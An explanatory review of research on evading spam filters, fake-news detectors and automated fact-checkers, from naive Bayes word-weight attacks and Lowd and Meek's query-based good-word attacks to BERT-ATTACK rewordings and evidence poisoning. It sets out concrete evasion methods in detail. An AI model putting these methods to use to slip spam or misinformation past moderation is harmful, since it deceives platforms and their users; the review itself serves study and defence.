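# Adversarial attacks on misinformation and credibility classifiers, from spam filters to neural fake-news detectors

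## What credibility classifiers do and what counts as an attack on them

A credibility classifier is a program that labels texts as credible or non-credible, for example to separate ordinary mail from spam or true claims from false ones. People whose texts get caught can rewrite them until they pass. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) illustrates this with an invented headline, "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" A platform that has dealt with similar scares will probably block it, so the writer changes "approaching" to "coming" and tries again. The new version is just as alarming to readers, and the attack has worked if the classifier labels it credible.

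The headline is an illustration, but similar messages circulated in a misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020. Researchers have studied this kind of rewriting since 2004, at first as a game between spam filters and spammers. They object that developers usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of texts, none of them written to get past the classifier. A classifier that labels 95% of such texts correctly may still do badly against one person who can submit thirty versions of the same text.

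### Four kinds of input

Where a classifier is weak depends a good deal on what it takes as input.

The simplest spam filters classify a message by how often each of its words appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. They ignore almost everything else about the message, including word order.

Many fake-news detectors work from writing style. Developers train them on articles from outlets whose reputation is already known, and the detector learns the vocabulary and phrasing typical of each group. It cannot check facts. In the hyperpartisan news data that Przybyła and colleagues use, an article's label comes from journalists' judgment of its publisher's overall bias, so an accurate report from a partisan site still counts as non-credible. A fabricated story in the style of a sober news agency should likewise have a decent chance of passing. Related classifiers detect propaganda,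 often sentence by sentence, by looking for techniques such as flag-waving, which can also appear in true sentences.

Automated fact-checkers compare a claim with evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. The systems pick out a claim worth checking, retrieve relevant documents and predict a verdict, and some also write a justification. Much of the research uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of short claims that people matched with sentences from Wikipedia. The possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For example, the correct verdict on the claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica is "refuted", because the matching evidence estimates his sales at 140 million worldwide. Some experiments give the system the right evidence and test only the verdict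 stage, so they don't measure retrieval failures.

Rumour detectors take a whole thread as input, meaning the first post and its replies. A rumour here is information without a reliable source, and some rumours turn out to be true. Bot detectors classify accounts rather than single texts, and can use features such as posting patterns as well as wording.

These differences also determine what an attacker can edit. The author of a rumour can rewrite the post and add replies from other accounts. If a fact-checker searches Wikipedia for evidence, the attacker can edit that evidence too.

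### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

Most classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely a text is to be non-credible, and label the text "non-credible" if the score is above a threshold, typically 0.5. A false positive is a legitimate text that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a non-credible text that scores below it.

Naive Bayes, a classic method for spam filtering, shows how a score comes about. The filter gives each word a weight: the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It then adds up the weights:

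score = log₂(odds of spam before reading) + sum over all words of log₂(frequency in spam ÷ frequency in legitimate mail)

The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each class of mail. They obviously aren't ("cheap" and "pills" tend to arrive together), but the assumption turns a hard calculation into a sum. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the message is spam. Take the five-word message "cheap pills shipped by Monday", with invented frequencies:

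| Word | Per 10,000 words of spam | Per 10,000 words of legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 8 | 1 | 8 | +3 |
| pills | 16 | 1 | 16 | +4 |
| shipped | 4 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| by | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | 2 | 8 | 1/4 | −2 |

The weights add up to +6. Suppose one message in five is spam. The odds before reading the message are then 1 to 4, which contributes −2 and brings the total to +4. This corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17, about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the message.

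Now the spammer writes "tablets" instead of "pills". If "tablets" occurs once per 10,000 words of spam and twice per 10,000 words of legitimate mail, its weight is −1. The total falls from +4 to −1, which lowers the odds of spam to 1 to 2 and the probability to 0.33. The message passes the filter, and the customer can still buy the same thing.

The operator could lower the threshold to 0.3 and catch the new version too, but this would block more legitimate mail. Raising it to 0.95 would protect legitimate mail better but let even the original message through. Either change reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and a single word would still be worth five points.

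A neural network has no such table of weights, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. An attacker usually has to use trial and error to find which word to change.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be the original text, y its correct label and f(x) the label the classifier gives it, where 1 means non-credible and 0 means credible. The attacker edits x into a new text, x*. Researchers call x* an adversarial example if the edit makes the classifier mislabel it, and they call the classifier under attack the victim.

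A meaning-preserving edit, such as changing "approaching" to "coming" or "pills" to "tablets", doesn't change the correct label. So if f(x) was right and f(x*) is different, the victim classifier has made an error.

A meaning-changing edit alters the correct label, so a classifier is wrong if its output stays the same. If the Bowie claim is edited to say that he did *not* only sell records in Jamaica, for example, the evidence now supports it, and a fact-checker that still answers "refuted" has failed. Researchers use such edits to test whether a system detects the change, but an attacker can also take a genuine news report that a classifier accepts, swap the names of the culprit and the victim, and publish the result.

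Whether an edit counts as an attack therefore depends on the correct label of the edited text, and this is where the field's evidence is weakest. Every edit to a text is visible, whereas an attacker can alter an image with noise too faint for anyone to see. Przybyła and colleagues give an example from their tests, a sentence annotated as propaganda that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". The classifier under attack, a small neural network, labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. After trying 26 rewordings, the attack program BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the network labelled the new sentence free of propaganda with 54.65% certainty.

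Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example because the meaning changes so little. But "despite" concedes a point and "given" offers a reason, so the sentence now argues something slightly different. The label "propaganda" is probably still correct because the loaded word "hysteria" is still there. An automatic attack requires the same judgement for every text it edits. The usual solution is to set a minimum similarity between x and x* and accept any edit that meets it, but Przybyła and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to choose a minimum that guarantees an unchanged label. Any reported success rate for meaning-preserving attacks therefore depends on how strictly somebody checked the meaning.

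### Where the attacker intervenes, and to what end

The edits described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the text that an already trained classifier judges. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data that a system learns from or retrieves. A spammer might open a few hundred mail accounts and mark his own messages as legitimate, hoping the filter will learn from those labels. An attacker targeting an automated fact-checker can leave the claim unchanged and plant false documents where the system searches for evidence. Liu and colleagues treat planted evidence and edited claims as separate families of attacks. A defence against odd wording in claims offers no protection against planted evidence, because the claim's wording doesn't change.

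Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the victim classifier's output at all, while a targeted attack must produce a particular output. For misinformation, Przybyła and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the text is non-credible (y = 1), the victim originally labelled it non-credible (f(x) = 1), and the victim labels the edited text credible (f(x*) = 0).

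An untargeted score includes edits that make the classifier label a credible text "non-credible", which doesn't help someone spread falsehoods, though it might help someone get a rival's accurate report taken down. It can also include edits that happen to correct the classifier's mistakes. Both kinds of edit show that the classifier is brittle, but only the targeted score estimates how much false material an attacker could get past it.

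### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows its internals. With the naive Bayes filter, the attacker has the table of weights. With a neural network, the attacker can calculate how strongly each part of the input pushes the score up or down (the gradient) and edit the most influential words first. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and learns by sending it many test inputs, called queries.

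Przybyła and colleagues consider both settings unrealistic for a social network. Platforms rarely publish their models and probably update them often, but an attacker rarely knows nothing about them, because developers tend to build on the same few popular designs. Their benchmark, BODEGA, therefore uses a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the classifier's general design, has its training data and sees its numerical score as well as its label.

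This still gives the attacker a lot of help. He can see from the score whether an edit that failed to flip the label at least moved it in the right direction, for example from 0.94 to 0.80. Someone whose post disappears from Facebook gets no such number. With the training data, an attacker can also build a surrogate classifier, an imitation of the victim, and prepare the attack on that with unlimited queries. BODEGA doesn't limit queries to the victim either, although it records how many each attack used. A real service could limit attempts or suspend the account long before the 26th rewording. Success in the grey-box setting shows that a weakness exists, and the number of queries gives some idea of whether anyone could exploit it in practice.

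### Where platforms use these classifiers

Platforms use classifiers to sort material before a person reviews it and to act without human review. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has for years used AI to detect spam and abusive posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and has begun testing tools built on large language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. It named scams and illicit drug sales as suitable work for the technology because the people behind them constantly change their tactics. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers predict trouble under those conditions.

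Meta's published figures don't settle whether the trouble has arrived. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of items produced, that could still mean hundreds of millions of false positives. The figure also excludes false negatives, the errors that evasion is meant to cause. In November Meta claimed that its latest systems make 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and detect 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that both numbers come from internal tests without independent verification. Meta employees had just told the *Guardian* that the automated systems often misread context, especially in languages other than English.

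Meta handles ordinary false claims differently. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States, and the programme closed there that April. "That means no new fact checks and no fact checkers," its policy chief Joel Kaplan wrote, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*. The replacement is Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. Liu and colleagues argue that the change increases reliance on automated fact-checking. That seems doubtful, since Meta replaced the professionals with volunteers, not with a program that checks claims against evidence.

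The change may have made evasion less worthwhile for this kind of content. Meta told its Oversight Board that a note brings no penalty and doesn't reduce a post's distribution, according to *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026). Notes are also rare. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) cites a count by the publication *Indicator*, which found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025. An author who faces a small chance of a harmless label has little reason to test 26 rewordings, while scammers have much more because Meta removes their posts.

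Meta kept its professional fact-checking programme outside the United States. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, but not in Brazil. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), the public cannot see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues unchanged. The same article says Meta intends the notes to replace fact-checking eventually but has given no date. On 12 November LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, objected to the replacement, which it still described as an announced plan, in a statement that appears in la diaria's *Verificadores de 20 países piden a plataformas, gobiernos y financiadores proteger* (2026).

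## 2002 to 2004: Spam filtering described as a game against the spammer

Spammers were rewriting their messages to get past filters before anyone described the contest mathematically. Early filters looked for suspicious words such as "Viagra" or "unsubscribe". As MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) explains, legitimate mail sometimes contains those words too, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Anyone who maintained a list of these words by hand had to keep adding to it.

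### Statistical filters and the tricks that followed

A statistical filter learns its list from examples. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) trained a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a weight for each word. They gave it 500 features, mostly single words, but also phrases such as "be over 21" and facts such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu". Because losing a real message is much worse than seeing a junk one, the filter blocked a message only if it calculated a probability of junk above 99.9%. On 251 test messages, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked nothing legitimate. In a more realistic trial on all the mail that one user received in a week, it caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked three legitimate ones, one of which was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam".

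Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) popularized the method four years later. Graham, a programmer, told the interviewer Haskins that he hadn't invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. His filter learned from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages and judged each new message by its fifteen most telling words. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. These figures come only from Graham's own inbox, but he argued that each user should have a filter trained on their own mail anyway.

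Graham also asked how well spammers could get past the filter if they knew exactly how it worked. He thought they would have to make their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which leaves little room for a sales pitch. An example in his essay suggests that they would not need to go that far. One spam message, in effect an accidental good-word attack, reached his inbox despite containing "guarantee" and "prices", because it also contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris". Graham wrote about programming languages and had a friend called Morris, so his filter treated these words as strong evidence of legitimate mail.

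Deliberate attempts to evade the filter did worse at first. Graham (2003) points out in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can either add words that look legitimate or use fewer that look like spam. Spammers tried adding random dictionary words and chunks of news articles, but most of those words were neutral to his filter and hardly changed the score. Misspelling words backfired, since nobody writes "V1agra" in a legitimate message. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Rewriting the pitch in plainer language was more promising but took a lot of work, because it is hard to sell a mortgage without using the word "mortgage". A year after the first essay, his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

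Some tricks exploited the difference between what a program reads and what a person sees. Graham-Cumming collected examples in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) while developing POPFile, a free mail filter. Spammers wrote white text on a white background, hid a news report about Iraq inside a bogus formatting tag, and cut sentences into vertical strips that a mail program reassembled on the screen. He later examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had gathered between July 2003 and April 2004. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) reports that 80% used some kind of trick and that hidden "good" words remained a favourite.

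However, the share of spam without any tricks was rising, and he thought some spammers had noticed that tricks made their messages easier to spot. But in mail that Hotmail users had classified by hand, Microsoft's Geoff Hulten found that the average number of tricks per spam message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004, according to an attendee's conference notes on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki (Apache, 2004). Both trends could be real if the spammers who still used tricks were using more of them.

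### Two players and their payoffs

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter's operator and a spammer. The operator decides how to label each message. The spammer can edit his own messages before sending them but can't alter legitimate mail. Each tries to get the highest average payoff.

In their experiments the operator earns 1 point for every correct label and loses 1 point for every spam message that reaches the inbox. Blocking a legitimate message costs 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment. These payoffs determine the threshold. If p is the probability that a message is spam and the penalty is 10, the average payoffs are:

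blocking = p − 10(1 − p)

delivering = (1 − p) − p

Blocking has the higher expected utility when the odds of spam, p/(1 − p), exceed 5.5 to 1, a probability above about 0.85. With a penalty of 1,000, the probability has to exceed 0.998, close to the 0.999 that Sahami and colleagues had chosen. The theory can also deduct from the operator's utility for each feature measured, but a spam filter needs almost no extra computation to read another word.

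The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses points for each edit. If he loses one point per edit, he will make up to about 20 edits to get a message through, and send it unchanged if it would need more. The lost points also represent damage to the advertisement, because a message that no longer helps sell the product is useless to him even if it arrives.

A game theorist would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if turning one message into another either takes one point from the spammer's score or is impossible. But to calculate it, the players would need the exact probability of every possible message. The general problem is too large to solve, since even with ten words, each present or absent, there are 1,024 possible messages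 and 2 to the power of 1,024 ways to label them.

They therefore let the players take turns. The operator trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on mail that no one has tampered with, the spammer works out his best attack on it, and the operator adapts the filter to that attack. Most of the paper deals with this single exchange.

### The cheapest disguise

Suppose the ordinary filter would block a message. The spammer needs to know how far its score lies above the threshold, a distance that Dalvi and colleagues call the gap. Scores here are log odds, so the effects of separate edits simply add up. His problem is then:

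minimise the total cost of the edits

subject to: sum of the drops in log odds ≥ gap

The spammer can either leave each word as it is or change it to one other value. The solution is the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost version of the message that the filter accepts.

The message "cheap pills shipped by Monday" from the earlier example scored +4. If the filter blocks anything above 0 (even odds), the spammer must lower the score by at least 4. Suppose all words are equally hard to add, and the best four available lower the score by 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The first three lower it by only 3.6 in total, and the fourth brings the total to 4.3, so the spammer needs at least four words. When all words are equally hard to add, the spammer can always choose the strongest first.

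How much editing the spammer needs depends on the threshold. With the penalty of 10, the operator blocks a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1, or 2.46 on the same scale. The gap shrinks to about 1.5, and two words are enough to get the message through. With the penalty of 1,000, it gets through unedited.

Picking words gets harder when they have different costs. Suppose the gap is 4 again and there are two candidates:

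| Word | Drop in score | Cost | Drop per point of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |

Adding word B alone covers the gap for three points. Word A covers more of the gap per point, but it leaves 1 uncovered, and a spammer who then adds B has used five points in total.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best combination of objects to fit in a limited space. No known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rounding scores to whole numbers and filling in a table of partial answers. With word A alone, covering a gap of up to 3 takes two points, and a gap of 4 can't be covered. Once word B is also available, the entry for a gap of 4 becomes three points. The program continues until it has considered every possible edit. The work grows with the size of the gap and the number of possible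 edits, rather than with the much larger number of combinations.

The program can also detect in advance some cases where no disguise within the spammer's budget will get the message past the filter. If the best word lowers the score by 1.5 per point of cost, a budget of 20 can lower it by at most 30. A spammer who needs to lower the score by 40 therefore skips the search and sends the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it.

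### Working backwards from the disguise

The operator now adapts the filter to this strategy. Ordinary naive Bayes estimates how often spammers write a message in a particular form. The adapted filter has to estimate how often spam *arrives* in that form, including messages that the spammer wrote differently and then disguised. Dalvi and colleagues calculate this by adding up the probabilities of all the originals:

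frequency of this text in spam after editing = sum of the frequencies of all spam originals that the spammer would send as this text

In another example with invented figures, naive Bayes estimates that a text appears 4 times per million legitimate messages and once per million spam messages. If one message in five is spam, the odds of spam are 1 to 16 and naive Bayes delivers it. But if this text is also the easiest disguise for more obvious spam that makes up another 127 per million spam messages, its frequency in spam rises from 1 to 128 per million and the odds become 8 to 1. The adapted filter then blocks the text, even with the 5.5-to-1 threshold.

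Trying every possible original would take far too long, but the disguise that takes the spammer the least effort contains no unnecessary edits, so undoing any one of them must push the message back over the threshold. Without even its weakest word, the four-word disguise above lowers the score by only 3.6, which doesn't close the gap of 4. The adapted filter tests an incoming message by undoing possible edits one at a time and checking whether naive Bayes would then have blocked it. The sum over originals one edit away gives only a lower bound on the true frequency, but Dalvi and colleagues found that it worked well in practice.

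In the model, whenever disguising a message that naive Bayes would block is worthwhile, the spammer does it. By the same logic, if such a message arrives undisguised, it can't be spam, so the adapted filter delivers it. This helps legitimate mail that looks a bit like spam, but it can also let through spam that the sender hasn't bothered to disguise.

### Results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two collections of messages. They report the errors for Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They split the collection into ten parts to test each filter on messages that weren't used to train it.

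They simulated three attacks. In the first, each added word cost one point, so the spammer could add about 20. In the second, each character cost 0.1 points, which allowed about 200 characters. In the third, the spammer couldn't add words but could replace existing ones with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at one point each. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the errors were:

| Attack | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked, naive Bayes | Spam missed, adapted filter | Legitimate mail blocked, adapted filter |
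|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words, cost per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, cost per character | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Without an attack, naive Bayes missed about a fifth of the spam. After the spammer added words, the filter missed all the spam and still blocked two legitimate messages, so the operator would have been slightly better off without it. Replacing words with synonyms was less effective, probably because many words have few synonyms. In the second collection, where more than half the messages were spam, the attacks pushed the average payoff of naive Bayes below zero.

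The adapted filter seems to undo the added-word attack completely, missing 93 messages compared with the original 94. It did worse against synonym swaps, missing 164 messages, about a third of the spam. With a penalty of 1,000, it missed 229 messages after synonym swaps, while naive Bayes missed 414.

But every spam message in these tests came from a spammer who followed the model exactly, which is why the missing entries in the first row of the table matter. Naive Bayes caught 387 spam messages before the attack and none after the spammer added words, so the spammer could disguise all 387 within the model's limits. By the paper's formulas, the adapted filter would deliver all of them if they arrived undisguised. About a fifth of the real spam that Graham-Cumming examined contained no tricks. An operator could block whatever either filter catches, but would then get the two false positives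 back.

The legitimate mail is another weak point. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, notes that researchers had already questioned whether mailing-list messages resemble the email most people receive. A linguistics list probably makes the spammer's work easier than usual, because its members use many words that rarely occur in spam.

The synonym attack also depends on treating all WordNet synonyms as equally good substitutes. Dalvi and colleagues report no check on whether the edited messages still made sense or would have sold anything. Some of the 408 messages that got past the filter may therefore have been useless as advertisements.

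### When the game continues

In reality, the spammer would respond to the adapted filter, and the operator would respond again. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of this exchange on Ling-Spam with the added-word attack. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the latest filter's labels and used it to plan disguises. The operator then adapted the filter to those disguises.

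The adapted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the operator's average payoff kept switching between two values instead of settling. Suppose "syntax" is one of the strongest signs of legitimate mail on the linguistics list. The spammer adds it to his messages. The next model learns from those messages that "syntax" is common in spam, so the word no longer helps the spammer and he drops it. In the following round only linguists use it, so the model treats it as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to adding it.

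Some of this back-and-forth comes from the simulation's design, because each new model learns only from the current round's messages. An operator who kept older spam in the training data would probably see smaller swings, because "syntax" wouldn't go back to being a sign of legitimate mail as soon as the spammer stopped using it. The same back-and-forth might still happen more slowly, since old spam becomes less useful as spammers change what they sell. Fawcett gives the example of an April 2003 campaign for playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted". It flooded inboxes and then faded, and few of its characteristic words remained good predictors of spam.

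### Who knows what

For this single exchange, Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer thinks he is facing ordinary naive Bayes and doesn't know the filter has adapted. If he does know, he can beat the adapted filter by adding more words than he would need against ordinary naive Bayes.

In the example above, four words lowered the score by 4.3 and left the message only 0.3 below the threshold. Suppose the spammer adds three more, worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The message is now 2.1 below the threshold. Its strongest legitimate-looking word, "Monday", is worth 2, so naive Bayes would accept the message even if any one word were removed. The adapted filter therefore finds no edit whose removal would have got the message blocked. It treats the message as undisguised and uses the ordinary score, which is low enough to pass. The seven added words use 7 points of the spammer's budget of 20.

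A spammer who isn't sure where the threshold is might add a few extra words for safety, even if he knows nothing about the adapted filter. The defence works best against someone who knows the ordinary filter precisely and changes his message no more than necessary. *Adversarial Classification* lists finding the spammer's best strategy against an adapted filter as its first open problem.

The operator must also know what each edit costs the spammer and how much a delivered message is worth to the spammer. The experiments gave the filter the exact figures. Dalvi and colleagues admit that an operator is unlikely to have these in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. They didn't test how the filter performs when the guess is wrong. They also assume that the spammer hasn't poisoned the training data.

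Whether a spammer can know a filter's weights depends partly on whether the filter is personal or shared. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, expected personal filters to be difficult to attack because each would have different weights. A spammer would have to send a test mailing after every change, and even then he might not learn whether it had worked. If many people share a filter, he can run a copy on his own computer. By early 2003 the company Assurance Systems was offering to run customers' messages through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, and report whether it would block them.

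The filter's failure to catch any of the 481 messages is therefore a worst case, in which the spammer can use the full table of weights to choose his words. The spammers who wrote to Graham in 2003 were adding words at random, and his filter caught nearly everything they sent. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how much an attacker can learn about a filter when he doesn't start with the table.

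## 2004 to 2008: Finding a spam filter's weak points without seeing inside it

A spammer who can't read a filter's weights can still send messages and see which ones arrive. John Graham-Cumming, the developer of POPFile, tried this on his own inbox and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that 0.04% of these messages got through.

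He then gave the imaginary spammer feedback by sending himself 10,000 copies of the message, each with different random words and a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody opens it. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second, "evil" filter on the words he had added. This produced a short list of words that worked. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report that lists "Berkshire", "Marriott", "wireless", "touch" and "comment" among them. Any one of these was enough to get the message into his inbox.

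Graham-Cumming called an attack "active" if the spammer gets feedback and "passive" if he doesn't. His active attack fails if the mail program blocks remote images. Sending 10,000 messages is also a lot of effort to reach one person, so the attack makes more sense against a filter that many people share.

But a passive attacker can do better than random words. On a Python mailing list, Skip Montanaro suggested collecting words from the web pages and posts where a target's address appears. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this too. About 40% of the uncommon words near his own address were "pure ham", meaning strong signs of legitimate mail. These words worked less well than the words from his 10,000 messages, but a program that harvests addresses could collect them automatically. Paul Graham's 2002 argument that spammers couldn't find out which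 words were typical of a particular person's mail was therefore too optimistic for anyone with a public presence online.

### Random words and common words

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), compared random dictionary words with common English words. They took a two-line advertisement for anti-spyware software, added between 10 and 400 words to it, and made 1,000 versions for each number of words. They tested the versions on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. SpamBayes has three labels: spam, legitimate and "unsure". Its verdicts on each set of 1,000 messages included:

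| Words added | Dictionary: spam | Dictionary: unsure | Dictionary: legitimate | Common: spam | Common: unsure | Common: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes. Whether that is true depends on the mail program, since some put "unsure" messages in the inbox and others move them to a separate folder. With 100 common words, the result no longer depends on the mail program. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, and 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed as legitimate.

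CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words even tended to raise its spam scores, perhaps because some of the resulting word sequences resembled spam it had been trained on.

All of these messages came from one short advertisement, which has few spam-like words to outweigh. Graham-Cumming also reports criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters use. Wittel and Wu themselves called for a larger test.

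### Word lists built from public text

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) used far more mail, 500,000 messages that volunteers among Hotmail's users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. Lowd and Meek developed two filters on these messages and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Everyone shared the same filters, because no volunteer had labelled enough mail to train a personal one.

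One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, now better known as logistic regression. Both methods add up word weights. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together so that the totals fit the training labels as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold to block 10% of legitimate mail. Few people would accept that rate, but part of the figure came from users mislabelling messages. The filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%, so the 10% setting probably didn't exaggerate the danger. At 10%, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

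To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

They tried three ways of choosing words without any feedback. The simplest was to take them at random from a dictionary. Another was to take the most frequent words in some public collection of text, such as Reuters news from 1987 or Usenet discussions from 1992. The third was to rank words by how much more common they were in such a collection than in a public archive of spam. Naive Bayes calculates its own weights in much the same way, so the spammer is in effect building a rough surrogate classifier from free material. The estimated numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked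 spam through were:

| Word list | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent words, Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Highest ratio, Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Highest ratio, written English | 133 | 305 |
| Highest ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Highest ratio, Usenet | 257 | 149 |

The best results, 112 and 149 words, slightly overstate how well the passive attack works, because a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which word source to use. Reuters was the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, while the reverse was true of Usenet.

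The table omits random dictionary words because they made messages look more like spam. Graham had found them roughly neutral in 2003, but in the Hotmail filters the average dictionary word counted slightly towards spam. Under naive Bayes, adding 132 of them raised a message's spam score by as much as the spammer needed to lower it. With maximum entropy, this took 555 words. Lowd and Meek adopt Graham-Cumming's explanation that an unusual word was more likely to come from a spammer than from a friend, because most mail was spam by then and spammers had been padding it with random words for some time.

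By contrast, adding enough dictionary words had gotten the advertisement past SpamBayes in Wittel and Wu's test. They had trained the filter on equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail from separate public collections, which may explain the difference.

### Testing words on a barely-spam message

In the active attacks, the spammer has an account behind the filter and can see whether each test message gets through, but not its score. He learns little from sending random groups of words, as Graham-Cumming did, if the filter blocks nearly all of them. Lowd and Meek solved this by finding a message so close to the threshold that a single word could change the result.

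The spammer starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks. He changes the passing message one word at a time, first removing words that aren't in the blocked message and then adding words that are, and tests it after every change. At some point the filter starts blocking it. The last version that passed and the first that was blocked differ by only one word, and both are close to the filter's threshold between legitimate mail and spam.

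The First-N attack tests dictionary words one at a time by adding each to the barely-spam message. If the message passes, the word goes on a list, and the attack stops when the list has N words. Suppose the message is 0.2 above the threshold on the log-odds scale of the earlier examples. Adding "Monday", with a weight of −2, gets it past the filter, but adding "by", with a weight of 0, doesn't. A word with a weight of −0.3 would also go on the list, and the spammer couldn't tell that "Monday" was much stronger.

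The Best-N attack sorts the words by using spammy ones as counterweights. To find these, the spammer adds dictionary words to the barely-legitimate message and notes which ones get it blocked. If "cheap", worth +3, is one of them, adding it to the barely-spam message puts that message 3.2 above the threshold. "Monday" can then no longer get the message through, but a word worth −3.5 can. Each counterweight separates stronger words from weaker ones, gradually narrowing the list to the best N. If ten counterweights in a row make no difference, the attack fills the remaining places at random from the words still under consideration.

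Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table compares the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The value of 60,000 queries depends on how much mail the spammer plans to send. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable if the resulting word list then gets 10 million messages past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many. First-N often needs fewer queries than its average, as more than 60% of runs found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries.

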